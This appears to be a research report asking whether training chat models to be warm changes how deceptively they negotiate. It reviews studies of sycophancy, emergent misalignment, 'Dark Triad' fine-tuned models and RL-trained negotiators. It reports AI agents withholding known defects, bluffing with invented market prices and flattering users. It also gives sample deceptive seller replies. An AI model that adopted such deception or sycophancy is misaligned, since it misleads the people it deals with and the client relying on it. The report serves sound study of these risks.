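# Does training chat models to be warm and empathetic change how ruthlessly they negotiate?

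## The question and the terms it needs

Chat models are programs that write replies in ordinary language, and the companies that build them work on how those replies sound. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" between its models and their users. The Decoder reported that after GPT-5 came out in 2025, users complained that it was colder than the older GPT-4o, and that OpenAI then made it friendlier.

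The same models now also work as agents, acting on somebody's behalf, and some of that work is haggling. Suppose a company trains a model to sound caring, and a man selling a used bicycle tells it to get the best price it can. A buyer writes that she is short of money and needs the bicycle to get to a new job she starts tomorrow. The model might go easier on her. It might write a kind sentence about the new job and then bargain as it would have anyway. Or it might use the fact that she cannot wait to push for a higher price. Does the warmth training make any of these more likely?

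### How developers make a model warmer

The easiest way to make a model warm is for an operator to tell it to be friendly and supportive in a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. This doesn't change the model itself, and the effect ends when the instructions are removed.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a finished model and train it further on example replies, which it learns to imitate. Ibrahim and colleagues started from real conversations between people and chat models, rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. This training shifts a model's internal weights to make text like the examples more probable, without instructing the model to care about anyone.

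In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has no example replies to copy, so it can drift towards any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour its designers never thought of.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and interferes with the model while it runs. At each layer of its computation a model holds a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers feed it texts that show a trait and texts that lack it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *v*. While the model is writing, they add a multiple of that direction to its current activations, *h*:

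*h* ← *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α should weaken it.

These are different interventions, and a finding about one is weak evidence about another. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. With instructions alone, telling Llama-3.1-8B to be warm everywhere raised its score on school mathematics problems from 0.390 to 0.646, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same problems fell from 0.915 to 0.846 as its instructions grew warmer.

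Their honesty results are more relevant to bargaining. One of their tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Qwen3-8B's honesty score was 0.31 before any training and 0.65 after warm fine-tuning on general conversations. When the same method and warm style were applied to a different set of examples, built from questions like those in the tests, the score fell to 0.22. Shi and colleagues also trained a no-tone control, a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same general conversations without the warm rewriting, and it scored 0.63. So nearly all of the rise to 0.65 came from the conversations rather than the warmth. Experiments on warmth training are hard to interpret without such a control.

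The paper's single reinforcement learning run, on one small model, raised empathy and lowered honesty. Someone could cite numbers from this paper to argue either that warmth makes models more honest or that it makes them less honest.

### Warmth, human-likeness and two kinds of empathy

In this report, warmth means how friendly, caring and validating a model's language sounds to the reader. Ibrahim and colleagues define it similarly, as "the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent". The intent doesn't have to be real, so a competent con artist would count as very warm.

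Human-likeness is different from warmth, since a curt and impatient reply can sound entirely human. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), human raters scored naturalness and emotional quality separately on five-point scales. Conversations steered towards empathy only in the opening turn scored 3.88 for naturalness and 3.18 for emotional quality, while those steered in every turn scored 3.41 and 3.39. The samples were small and the differences between these conditions were not statistically significant, so the results illustrate the distinction more than they prove it.

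Empathy covers two capacities that affect a negotiator differently. Cognitive empathy is working out what another party feels, wants or fears. Affective empathy is being moved by it, so that harm to the other party counts against an action. A bicycle seller with cognitive empathy sees that the buyer cannot wait, and if he also has affective empathy, he treats her trouble as a reason not to push for a higher price. For a model, affective empathy here means behaving as if harm to the other party counted against an action, whether or not the model feels anything.

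Researchers who measure "empathy" in models usually isolate neither of these. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) split empathy in peer-support messages into emotional acknowledgement, interpretation of the person's situation, and questions that invite them to say more. They computed a steering direction for each. In all three models, the directions for acknowledgement and interpretation were partly opposed (cosines between −0.25 and −0.32, where −1 is exactly opposite). Steering towards interpretation raised interpretation in every model and reduced acknowledgement in two of the three. A developer who reports that a model has become "more empathetic" may therefore have raised one component and lowered another.

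All three are also features of wording, and a classifier scores them from the text. A seller can write "that sounds stressful" without giving anything up. Only an action against the seller's own interest, such as lowering the price or making an inconvenient admission, is evidence of affective empathy in the sense used here.

### Sixty, a hundred and eighty-five

A little bargaining theory is enough for what follows. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still rather deal than walk away. Say that the bicycle's owner would accept anything from $60 up and the buyer would pay anything up to $100. Every price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the gap of $40 is the surplus that they have to divide. If they settle at $85, the seller gains 85 − 60 = 25 and the buyer gains 100 − 85 = 15. The seller's share of the surplus is

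(85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 25 / 40 = 62.5%.

An even split would put the price at $80. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses that midpoint as its benchmark for a deal between fully informed parties. In that case, the midpoint matches the solution that the mathematician John Nash derived from a few conditions of fairness and efficiency.

Each side usually knows only its own limit. If the buyer believes that the owner cannot go below $84, then $85 looks like a good price to her, so the owner has a motive to make her believe it. Lies like this mostly affect how the $40 is divided. But if both sides overstate their limits, there may be no sale, and neither gets any of the $40.

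A lie about the goods is worse, because it can leave the buyer worse off than if she had made no deal. Suppose that the bicycle's frame has a hidden crack, and that the buyer would pay no more than $70 if she knew. The real surplus is then only $10. At a price of $85, the seller still gains $25, but the buyer loses $15. The seller can cause this loss just by not mentioning the crack. In the experiments in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), seller agents knew of a transmission fault in what they were selling, and every seller model withheld it when it threatened the sale. An automatic monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations.

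### The same price, four ways

In the sound bicycle example, the buyer now offers $75. The owner paid $50 for the bicycle and fitted new brakes last month, and nobody else has asked about it. His agent could send any of these four replies.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Congratulations on the new job! I'd be so glad to see this bike take you there. I'm staying at $85, as the brakes are only a month old, but do come and try it before you decide." | "Congratulations on the new job! I'd be so glad to see this bike take you there, so I'll be open with you: $85 is just what I paid, and someone else is coming for it tonight." |
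| **Cold** | "The price is $85. The brakes are a month old. I'm not lowering it." | "The price is $85. That's what I paid. Someone else is coming for it tonight." |

If she accepts any of the four replies, the sale is the same, with 62.5% of the surplus going to the seller. The replies therefore can't be told apart by price, and sorting them by tone alone would group honest replies with deceptive ones. The two deceptive replies contain the same two lies, but the warm one also pretends to be candid, which may well make the lies more effective.

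The honest replies are also firmer than they look. An agent that says "I'm not lowering it" is stating a decision, and the statement is true if the agent sticks to it. "I can't go any lower" would be false, because the owner would take $60.

Negotiation scholars have long advised people to be "soft on the people" and "hard on the problem". Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, treat these as separate dimensions, warmth and dominance. Dominance means assertive, competitive behavior, and a dominant negotiator can be warm or cold. Vaccaro and Curhan also caution that the warmth an AI agent displays need not reflect a stable disposition, though a person's might.

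### Hard, manipulative, ruthless

Hard bargaining means pursuing a good deal firmly but honestly, for example by refusing to concede. It can look nasty in the data. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o agents a personality low in agreeableness, the trait of being cooperative, trusting and considerate. The agents moved off their opening offer in 90% of negotiations and accepted a deal in 1%. Turning down offers this often makes an agent hard to reach a deal with, but it isn't deception.

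A manipulative tactic influences the other side through false claims, feigned emotion or pressure on a weakness. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) give a compatible definition in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*: manipulation distorts, withholds or arranges information to undermine an informed decision. This distinguishes it from persuasion by checkable evidence and from coercion, which restricts what the other side can do.

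Withholding information is hard to classify, because nobody expects a seller to announce his lowest price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score honesty about one's own limit from 0 to 4. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true statements score 1, and keeping quiet without lying scores a neutral 2. Openness that serves one's own interest scores 3, and help given against one's own interest scores 4. It seems reasonable to count silence about one's own limit as hard bargaining and silence about a cracked frame as manipulation, since the crack changes what the buyer is getting.

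A tactic is ruthless if it pursues gain without regard for the harm it causes, for example by breaking a promise or exploiting someone's distress. Ruthless tactics are often manipulative too, but either trait can occur without the other. If an agent agrees in good faith to sell for $85, then sells to a later bidder for $90 and leaves the first buyer with no way to get to work, it has been ruthless but hasn't manipulated anyone. A small lie that costs a rich collector two dollars is manipulative but hardly ruthless.

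We also need to separate willingness (how often a model uses such tactics when it stands to gain), ability (how well it can carry them out) and success (whether they work), because training can change one without changing the others. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the untrained model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to. Rewards that favoured the business over the customer did not clearly increase that rate. But fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception raised the share of lies that worked from 41% to about 77%, whether the grading was meant to encourage deception or honesty.

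Lying also doesn't reliably get a model a better deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain against copies of themselves, with one side knowing both reservation prices and the other knowing only its own. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on the honesty scale, well within the misleading range, but still got the smaller share of the surplus. In *PieArena* (2026), which set different models against each other, models that lied more than their opponents got the larger share. A model's average price is therefore a poor guide to its willingness to deceive, which is the main concern of the question about warmth training.

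### Four answers and a missing experiment

People could hold any of four views on how warmth training affects negotiation. The first is that a model trained to sound caring also becomes kinder in its conduct and bargains more fairly. The second is that warmth changes how a model talks but not its tactics. The third is that empathy makes a model better at manipulation, because it can exploit people more effectively when it reads them well and has their trust. The fourth is that warmth training makes a model flatter and mislead, because the model learns sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy). Ibrahim and colleagues found roughly this in question-answering.

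An experiment to decide between them would fine-tune one copy of a model for warmth and another as a no-tone control, put both through the same negotiations with something to gain by lying, and count the manipulative and ruthless tactics each uses. A search of research papers and the wider web in late 2026 found no published study that does this.

Several studies come close to testing this. Chebrolu and colleagues steered a model towards empathy in text-message conversations and, separately, towards counter-offers and politeness in haggling over classified-advertisement goods. In the haggling, they recorded agreements, prices and politeness, but not lies. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the agents differed in warmth because they had different instructions. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive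 dialogues and then had it guard a sum of money against an agent asking for it. The fine-tuned model gave away 83.5% of the money, while the original gave away 12.4%. The dialogues contained no refusals by the model, which may explain the increase, and a set of warm conversations could easily lack them too.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) studied the opposite of warmth by fine-tuning models towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. These models told more deceptive lies, 1.44 on average against 1.03 for the originals. Training for kindness may not have the reverse effect, because kindness and selfishness may not be two ends of one scale inside these models. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a model towards altruism, and its average gift to a stranger out of $100 rose from $15 to as much as $55. Steering it away from altruism had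 weak and erratic effects, and at the strongest settings the gifts went up.

Another weakness of evidence from neighbouring tasks is that a model's behaviour in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of five settings, including bargaining, sales and debate. The average correlation between the rankings in different settings was 0.055, which is close to zero.

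## The case that a kinder model bargains more fairly

A language model's first and longest stage of training is predicting the next word in an enormous body of human writing. It predicts better if it learns which traits go together in people. In most stories, a neighbour who sits up all night with a sick child does not later cheat the parents when selling them a car. So when a developer trains the model to write like a caring person, it might also pick up that person's other traits, including a reluctance to lie to a buyer in urgent need.

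Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the theory behind this hope. They hold that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first training, and that later training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. One way to picture this is to treat each training example as evidence about who is writing. Characters who would plausibly have written the example gain weight, and the others lose it:

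weight after ∝ weight before × chance that this character writes such a reply

Suppose a model has learned three kinds of seller, and a developer fine-tunes it on a warm reply. The numbers here are invented.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of a warm reply | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and honest | 50% | 0.8 | 77% |
| Blunt exploiter | 40% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Charming swindler | 10% | 0.8 | 15% |

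The two exploitative characters' combined share falls from 50% to 23%, which supports the case that warmth training makes a model bargain more fairly. But the charming swindler's own share rises. The kind seller outweighs him five to one both before and after the training, and more warm replies will never change that ratio, because both characters write them equally often. Warmth training can remove the blunt exploiter, but whether that is enough depends on how common charming swindlers are in the model's pretraining data.

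It is hard to tell from released models whether warmth makes a model bargain more fairly. Anthropic describes training its model Claude "to respond warmly and empathetically, and to generally have good character". If Claude bargains fairly, that may be due entirely to its good character rather than its warmth.

### Insecure code and bad character

Most of the evidence that training one trait changes others comes from training that makes models worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent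 misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

In a control experiment that bears directly on warmth, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for it, say for teaching. That model did not turn bad in the same way. Since the code was identical, they suggest that the intent implied by the examples makes the difference. Someone who secretly puts a security hole in a client's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, unlike a teacher who writes the same code for a class.

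If models generalize from the intent that their training replies imply, training on warm replies should make a model bargain more fairly only to the extent that those replies imply real care. A reply such as "Congratulations on the new job!" implies very little care.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. They then compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that resembled misaligned characters. One of these, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign it.

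Persona vectors are a related way to look for characters inside a model. Researchers compute them in the same way as the steering direction *v* described earlier, but need only describe the trait in plain words. The method turns that description into contrasting instructions (be evil, be kind), which replace the contrasting texts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use the resulting vector to monitor a trait or to suppress one that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that researchers using such vectors found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly enough to account for the misbehaviour.

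Directions like these turn the idea of a bundle into something that researchers can measure. Let *w* be a model's direction for warmth and *u* its direction for fair dealing, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Training that moves the model a distance *s* along *w* also moves it along *u* by

*s* · cos θ

If the cosine between warmth and fair dealing is 0.5, half of any gain in warmth carries over to fairness. If it is 0, nothing carries over, and if it is negative, the model gets less fair as it gets warmer. This assumes that the traits are linear, which is at best an approximation.

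Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied the angle between a model's internal directions for warmth and for a different trait, compliance with harmful requests. Ordinary warmth training often made their models more likely to comply. When the training conversations instead paired difficult users with warm, calming replies, the models stayed warm and became less likely to comply, and there were signs that the two directions had moved apart. Warmth training can therefore have an unintended effect on another trait, and the choice of training examples can reduce it.

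Researchers still disagree about why narrow training changes a model's behavior so broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues for explaining this by the training data and by how similarly the model represents different inputs, without comparing models to people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open because each explanation is based on different models and data. It also notes that different kinds of bad training produce different kinds of bad behavior, which a single scale from good to bad inside the model would not predict. For example, models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things.

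Emergent misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity on them before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training examples. If kindness spreads just as unevenly, a model trained on consoling conversations might show restraint toward a buyer who talks about her troubles but not toward a program that sends only numbers.

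### Thirty-six questionnaire items

The "Dark Triad" models mentioned earlier are more relevant to negotiation than models that write insecure code. Lulla, Collins and colleagues studied narcissism (grandiosity and a sensitive ego), psychopathy (callousness and shallow emotion) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation with flexible morals). They first used questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games to profile 318 people recruited online, then tried to create the same traits in models.

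The empathy questionnaire has three scales. One measures cognitive empathy, and another, called affective resonance, measures compassion. The third, affective dissonance, concerns perverse reactions such as enjoying someone else's pain. Despite the scale's name, a high score means that the person does *not* react this way, so a falling score is a sign of callousness.

Among the human participants, a low score on that scale was the best predictor of a dark personality overall (standardised coefficient −0.25). The coefficient for cognitive empathy was small and positive (0.05), so darker participants were, if anything, slightly better at reading others.

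For the second study, Lulla and colleagues turned older personality questionnaires into training data. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever was darker. There were only 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out some of the psychopathy items for its models. The researchers trained versions of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and ran each version through the tests five times.

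| | Before fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective dissonance, 1–5 (lower = more callous) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Cognitive empathy, 1–5 | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Endorses harm that duty and consequences both rule out | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Endorses harm that serves a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
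| Honest messages that help the other player, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

Of the tests in the table, the lying test is the closest to bargaining. The model has information that the other player lacks and that affects both players' payoffs, and it can earn more at the other player's expense by sending a false message. A seller who knows about a crack in the frame is in much the same position.

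This table strongly supports the view that traits come in bundles. Training on a few dozen opinions changed how the models answered questions about empathy, judged dilemmas and treated another player. The researchers tested the dark traits with a separate questionnaire that shared no items with the training set, so the models were not just repeating answers from training. Callousness rose in every dark version while the score for reading other people held steady or went up, so the bundle did not include every good trait. Being callous but still able to read people is a worrying combination in a negotiator.

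The link between callousness and lying is weaker than it first looks. Of the three types of model, the narcissistic ones lied the most but were the least callous by their affective dissonance scores, though those scores varied so much between runs and models that their order could be due to chance. Lulla and colleagues point out that narcissism in their human sample was also associated with more lying and better cognitive empathy. But when they tested their statistical model on people it had not seen, it predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average would have (a cross-validated R² of −0.09). It predicted psychopathy much better (0.54).

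Lulla and colleagues stress that the training items contained no instruction to deceive. But among the 36 Machiavellian items, the model strongly disagrees that "there is no excuse for lying to someone else" and strongly agrees that it would cheat if it were unlikely to get caught, so it is not very surprising that the training led to lying in a game. They also included a system prompt telling the models that they simulate personality profiles and will emulate the behaviour that goes with specific traits. The models may therefore have been following the prompt by playing a character they had learned in fine-tuning. To do that well, a model must still know which traits belong together, which supports half of the argument. The other half is that training changes a model even when nobody has asked it to play a part, and this study supports that less strongly than Betley's does.

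### A loving persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt eleven different characters, including a "loving" one and a "misaligned" one. The loving character is gentle and validating, with a deep love for all living beings. The misaligned character is a saboteur who hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

The training method starts with about ten first-person sentences describing the character. A larger model answers a set of prompts while following this description, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. Training then teaches the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Next, the small model writes at length about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it again on 12,000 of these texts.

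The researchers tested what had changed by repeatedly offering a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and telling it to adopt one without revealing which. A second model guessed the choice from the reply. After many thousands of rounds, each of about 150 traits had a rating like a chess player's. The loving models had moved towards gentle traits and away from arrogant ones, although the descriptions concentrated on the traits the researchers wanted. The three models had also become more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. This is good evidence that training part of a cluster of traits shifts the whole cluster.

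This evidence is about style, though. The other tests checked whether a model stayed in character when told to stop, whether its replies were coherent, and whether it still performed well on standard benchmarks. A model could not gain anything by lying in any of them. Maiya and colleagues write that the training changes "manner over content", and give the example of a user who asks where to buy steroids. The caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all decline to help, each in its own voice.

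TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks, is slightly closer to a test of honesty because it measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Loving training lowered Llama's score from 45.9% to 45.4% and Qwen's from 54.7% to 47.4%, but raised Gemma's from 43.9% to 46.6%. These results give no sign that training a model to be loving also makes it more truthful. The misaligned versions scored between 34% and 36%, but their description included instructions to give plausible, misleading advice.

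A third character, "flourishing", is also benevolent, but its description has it tell hard truths and stay ethical. It was rated more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic than the loving character, on a test that measured only style. A user might find the two equally pleasant, but a buyer who asks about the frame would presumably rather deal with the flourishing character.

### What deters deceit in people

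The argument assumes that traits go together in models as they do in people, so it matters whether caring people bargain more honestly. In *Moral Emotions and Unethical Bargaining*, Taya Cohen (2009) ran two studies that compared people's personalities with how strongly they disapproved of tactics such as lies and bribes. People with more affective empathy disapproved more of misrepresentation, gathering information improperly, attacking an opponent's network of contacts, and feigning emotion to manipulate the other side. People who were better at taking another's perspective, a form of cognitive empathy, did not disapprove more of these tactics.

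The warm and deceptive seller used feigned emotion, the most interesting tactic on that list, when he made a show of candour about the bicycle. A model trained to write caring sentences is well equipped to do the same. In humans, empathy for the buyer seems to create a dislike of faking emotion, but warmth training doesn't guarantee a similar aversion in a model.

In Cohen's second study, people prone to guilt disapproved of false promises, but empathy no longer predicted disapproval once she accounted for guilt. Her explanation is that a false promise is a comparatively private wrong, while empathy restrains people when the harm to someone else is plain to see. A seller might feel warm towards the buyer while falsely promising to hold the bicycle until Friday. If these traits are linked in models as they are in people, warmth may reduce false promises less than it reduces open exploitation.

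Both studies are correlational, and they measured what people condemned, which people sometimes do anyway when money is at stake. The second half of the finding has some experimental support. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes experiments, led by Jason Pierce, in which taking a competitor's perspective prompted people to behave unethically. The first half, that caring deters deceit, would be more convincing with similar experimental support.

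### Does the bundle work in reverse?

Even if training a model to be callous makes it lie, training it to be warm may not make it more honest, especially if it wasn't callous to begin with.

Lulla and colleagues also trained "light" versions of every model on the same items with the opposite answers. These versions scored lower on dark traits than the originals, 1.89 against 2.73 on a five-point scale. The effects on lying and moral choices matter most here, but they are harder to use because the paper shows them only in supplementary charts, without stating the numbers.

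There was also little room for improvement on empathy. The original models already scored 4.64 out of 5 on affective dissonance, which left them 0.36 points to gain, while the Machiavellian versions lost 2.25. Yet those same original models told selfish lies in 34.3% of their chances. A model can profess almost perfect fellow feeling and still cheat the other player one time in three. That should worry anyone who hopes that making the professions warmer will fix the cheating. (Whether such questionnaires are valid for models at all is a separate problem.)

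Sun and Zhang's steering in economic games was lopsided too, though in the encouraging direction.

The best evidence that training a model to behave well in one area improves its behavior in others comes from Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a small model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests in their test. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful replies, and the other half answered one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the replies to harmful requests to fit one of four written sets of principles, based on duty, consequences, virtue or obedience to humans.

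Every version became much safer on other kinds of requests, including kinds that the researchers had removed from the training data. Even the worst version's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the starting model's. The versions also tended to adopt the moral outlook of the replies they were trained on. For example, a model trained on consequentialist replies to harassment requests agreed more with utilitarian statements about very different matters. So training a model to behave well in a narrow area can improve its conduct broadly, much as narrow bad training worsens it, and the effect is more specific than a general shift towards being nice.

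The training examples, however, showed a character refusing to do wrong and reasoning about morality, and nothing in the training made the replies warmer. Obedience gave the weakest results of the four. The model trained on it was the least safe when the examples covered all kinds of harm, and the worst of the models trained on a narrower range of harms was also an obedient one. Warm conversation resembles obedience in that both involve giving people what they want. Refusing a stranger's harmful request is also a different skill from telling a buyer the truth when it costs your client $15.

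Later training may also undo good training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the material about AI in models' first training. Some models, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI, started out with much lower rates of misalignment. All of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Wang and colleagues' quick repair with harmless examples shows that later training can undo bad training as well. In both cases, the most recent training largely decided the outcome. A company that buys a warm model and then fine-tunes it on aggressive sales calls should not count on the warmth to restrain it.

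The last difficulty is that rejecting the items on a dark questionnaire is different from adopting a warm tone. The Machiavellian items that the model strongly agrees with include "It is wise to flatter important people" and the advice to tell people what they want to hear. A light model learns to reject both, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training made models more sycophantic, which moves them closer to Machiavellianism. A few of the psychopathy items do concern warmth, such as whether one's friends would call one a warm person, but dozens of others concern stealing, violence and using people. Even if a light model bargained very well, nobody could attribute that to the few items about warmth.

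Training data that contained kindness at the speaker's own expense might well make a model a fairer bargainer, as the invented sellers at the start of this section suggest. The charming swindler writes warm replies as readily as the kind seller does, so those replies don't help tell them apart. But he would very rarely write, "I'd love you to have this bike, but you should know that the frame is cracked." If the kind seller writes something like that half the time and the swindler once in a hundred, a single such example raises the odds in favor of the kind seller from 5 to 1 to 250 to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues' rewriting was not meant to add such examples, because it aimed to keep the content of each reply.

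## The case that warmth is only a manner of speaking

Some people think that warmth training changes how a model talks but not its tactics, just as a company can give its call-centre staff a friendlier script without changing its refund policy. A model that learned exactly what Ibrahim and colleagues meant to teach would write kinder sentences and make the same decisions as before.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model wherever its own text would have differed from the training example. If the examples are ordinary conversations with a caring tone added, most of the differences are in the wording. Few of those conversations are likely to involve a hidden defect or a secret price limit, so the model can learn very little about either from them. On this view, its bargaining habits must come from somewhere else. Its initial training text included plenty of haggling, its developers may have trained it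 on tasks scored by result, and its instructions give it a goal.

The theory that models learn characters doesn't rule this out, because friendly replies alone can't distinguish the kind seller from the charming swindler.

Some evidence from outside negotiation fits this view. Maiya and colleagues' caring and sarcastic models both declined to help with steroids, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But a model gives up nothing by refusing such requests, whereas it often has something to gain by lying in a negotiation.

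### A reward with no term for tone

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to represent a client in two price negotiations, two games of dividing up goods, a job offer and the scheduling of a meeting. Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning with one score at the end of each episode. In one of the price negotiations, that score is the client's share of the surplus, so the bicycle seller's agent would score 0.625 for a sale at $85. If there is no deal, both sides score 0.

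All four of the replies to the bicycle buyer (warm or cold, honest or deceptive) earn that 0.625 if she accepts. They can differ only in how often she accepts:

average score = chance of a deal × share of the surplus

Suppose, using invented percentages, she would accept the warm, honest reply 50% of the time and the warm, deceptive one 70% of the time. The honest reply then averages 0.31 and the deceptive one 0.44, so training makes the deceptive reply more common. Training would also make kind words more common if they closed more deals. A model trained this way can learn courtesy and lying together because both close more deals, without any connection between its courtesy and how it treats people.

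The best evidence that tone and strategy can change independently comes from the negotiation setting Hua and colleagues built from Craigslist advertisements for used goods. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the untrained model hardly ever tried a low opening offer, so they first fine-tuned the model on example negotiations and then used reinforcement learning.

| Buyer in the Craigslist setting | Untrained | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning |
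|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offers below the client's own target price | 3% | 71% | 78% |
| Messages with courteous language | 53% | 15% | 51% |
| Messages with firm language, such as "final offer" | 3% | 3% | 23% |

Courtesy collapsed and then came back, while the opening offers got tougher at both stages. If courtesy and softness were a single trait in this model, the return of the courtesy should have softened the bargaining. (For firm language after reinforcement learning, the paper gives 13.3% in one place and 23% in another. Either is a large rise.)

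In one pair of negotiations, the training got the client a lower price. The listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209, which gave the seller a rough idea of its target, and eventually paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and settled at $190.

The pattern was similar in two other settings. In the job negotiation, courteous messages rose from 35% to 40% and firm ones from 2% to 43%. In a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood, courteous messages rose from 16% to 59% and firm ones from 1% to 11%. In the other game of dividing goods, courteous messages also rose, but firm ones began and ended at 2%. Hua and colleagues call the usual result "polite commitment".

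Most of what the model learned was hard bargaining. In the second price setting, 62% of the untrained model's opening messages revealed the client's price limit or budget, and training almost eliminated this. But in the Craigslist setting, the share of messages that cited market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after fine-tuning on example negotiations, before reinforcement learning began. The model had no information about market prices, so it invented some of these claims. Hua and colleagues call this learned bluffing and count it as a limitation. The timing shows that the examples introduced the habit, and the outcome score used in reinforcement learning did not penalize it.

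Hua and colleagues trained a model's strategy and found that its courtesy survived, which is good evidence for half of the claim. Warmth training raises the opposite question, whether training a model's tone changes its strategy. Courteous language is also a weak measure of warmth, since a phrase like "Thank you for your patience" is courteous but would make hardly anyone feel cared for.

Two of their other results count against the view. The first is that the untrained model negotiated softly as well as politely, giving away its client's secrets and often conceding at the first refusal. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the traits that make a model a pleasant assistant, such as openness and eagerness to agree. Tone and conduct may therefore be linked at first and diverge only once somebody trains the model for results.

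The other awkward result is that training on one task changed scores on another. Training on Craigslist haggling raised the score in the second price setting from 0.174 to 0.491, as one would expect from two similar tasks. But training the model to schedule meetings, a task with no prices, cut its Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. Training on warm conversations might therefore also change how a model bargains, even if nobody bargains in them.

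### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created a more open-ended business simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model handles stock, orders, prices and daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that each run starts with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and that only the final bank balance counts towards the score.

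In a multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods, transfer money and use a tool to report unfair behaviour. Each operates under a human name that hides which model it is, but not that it is an AI system.

The instructions are blunt. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the order to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance".

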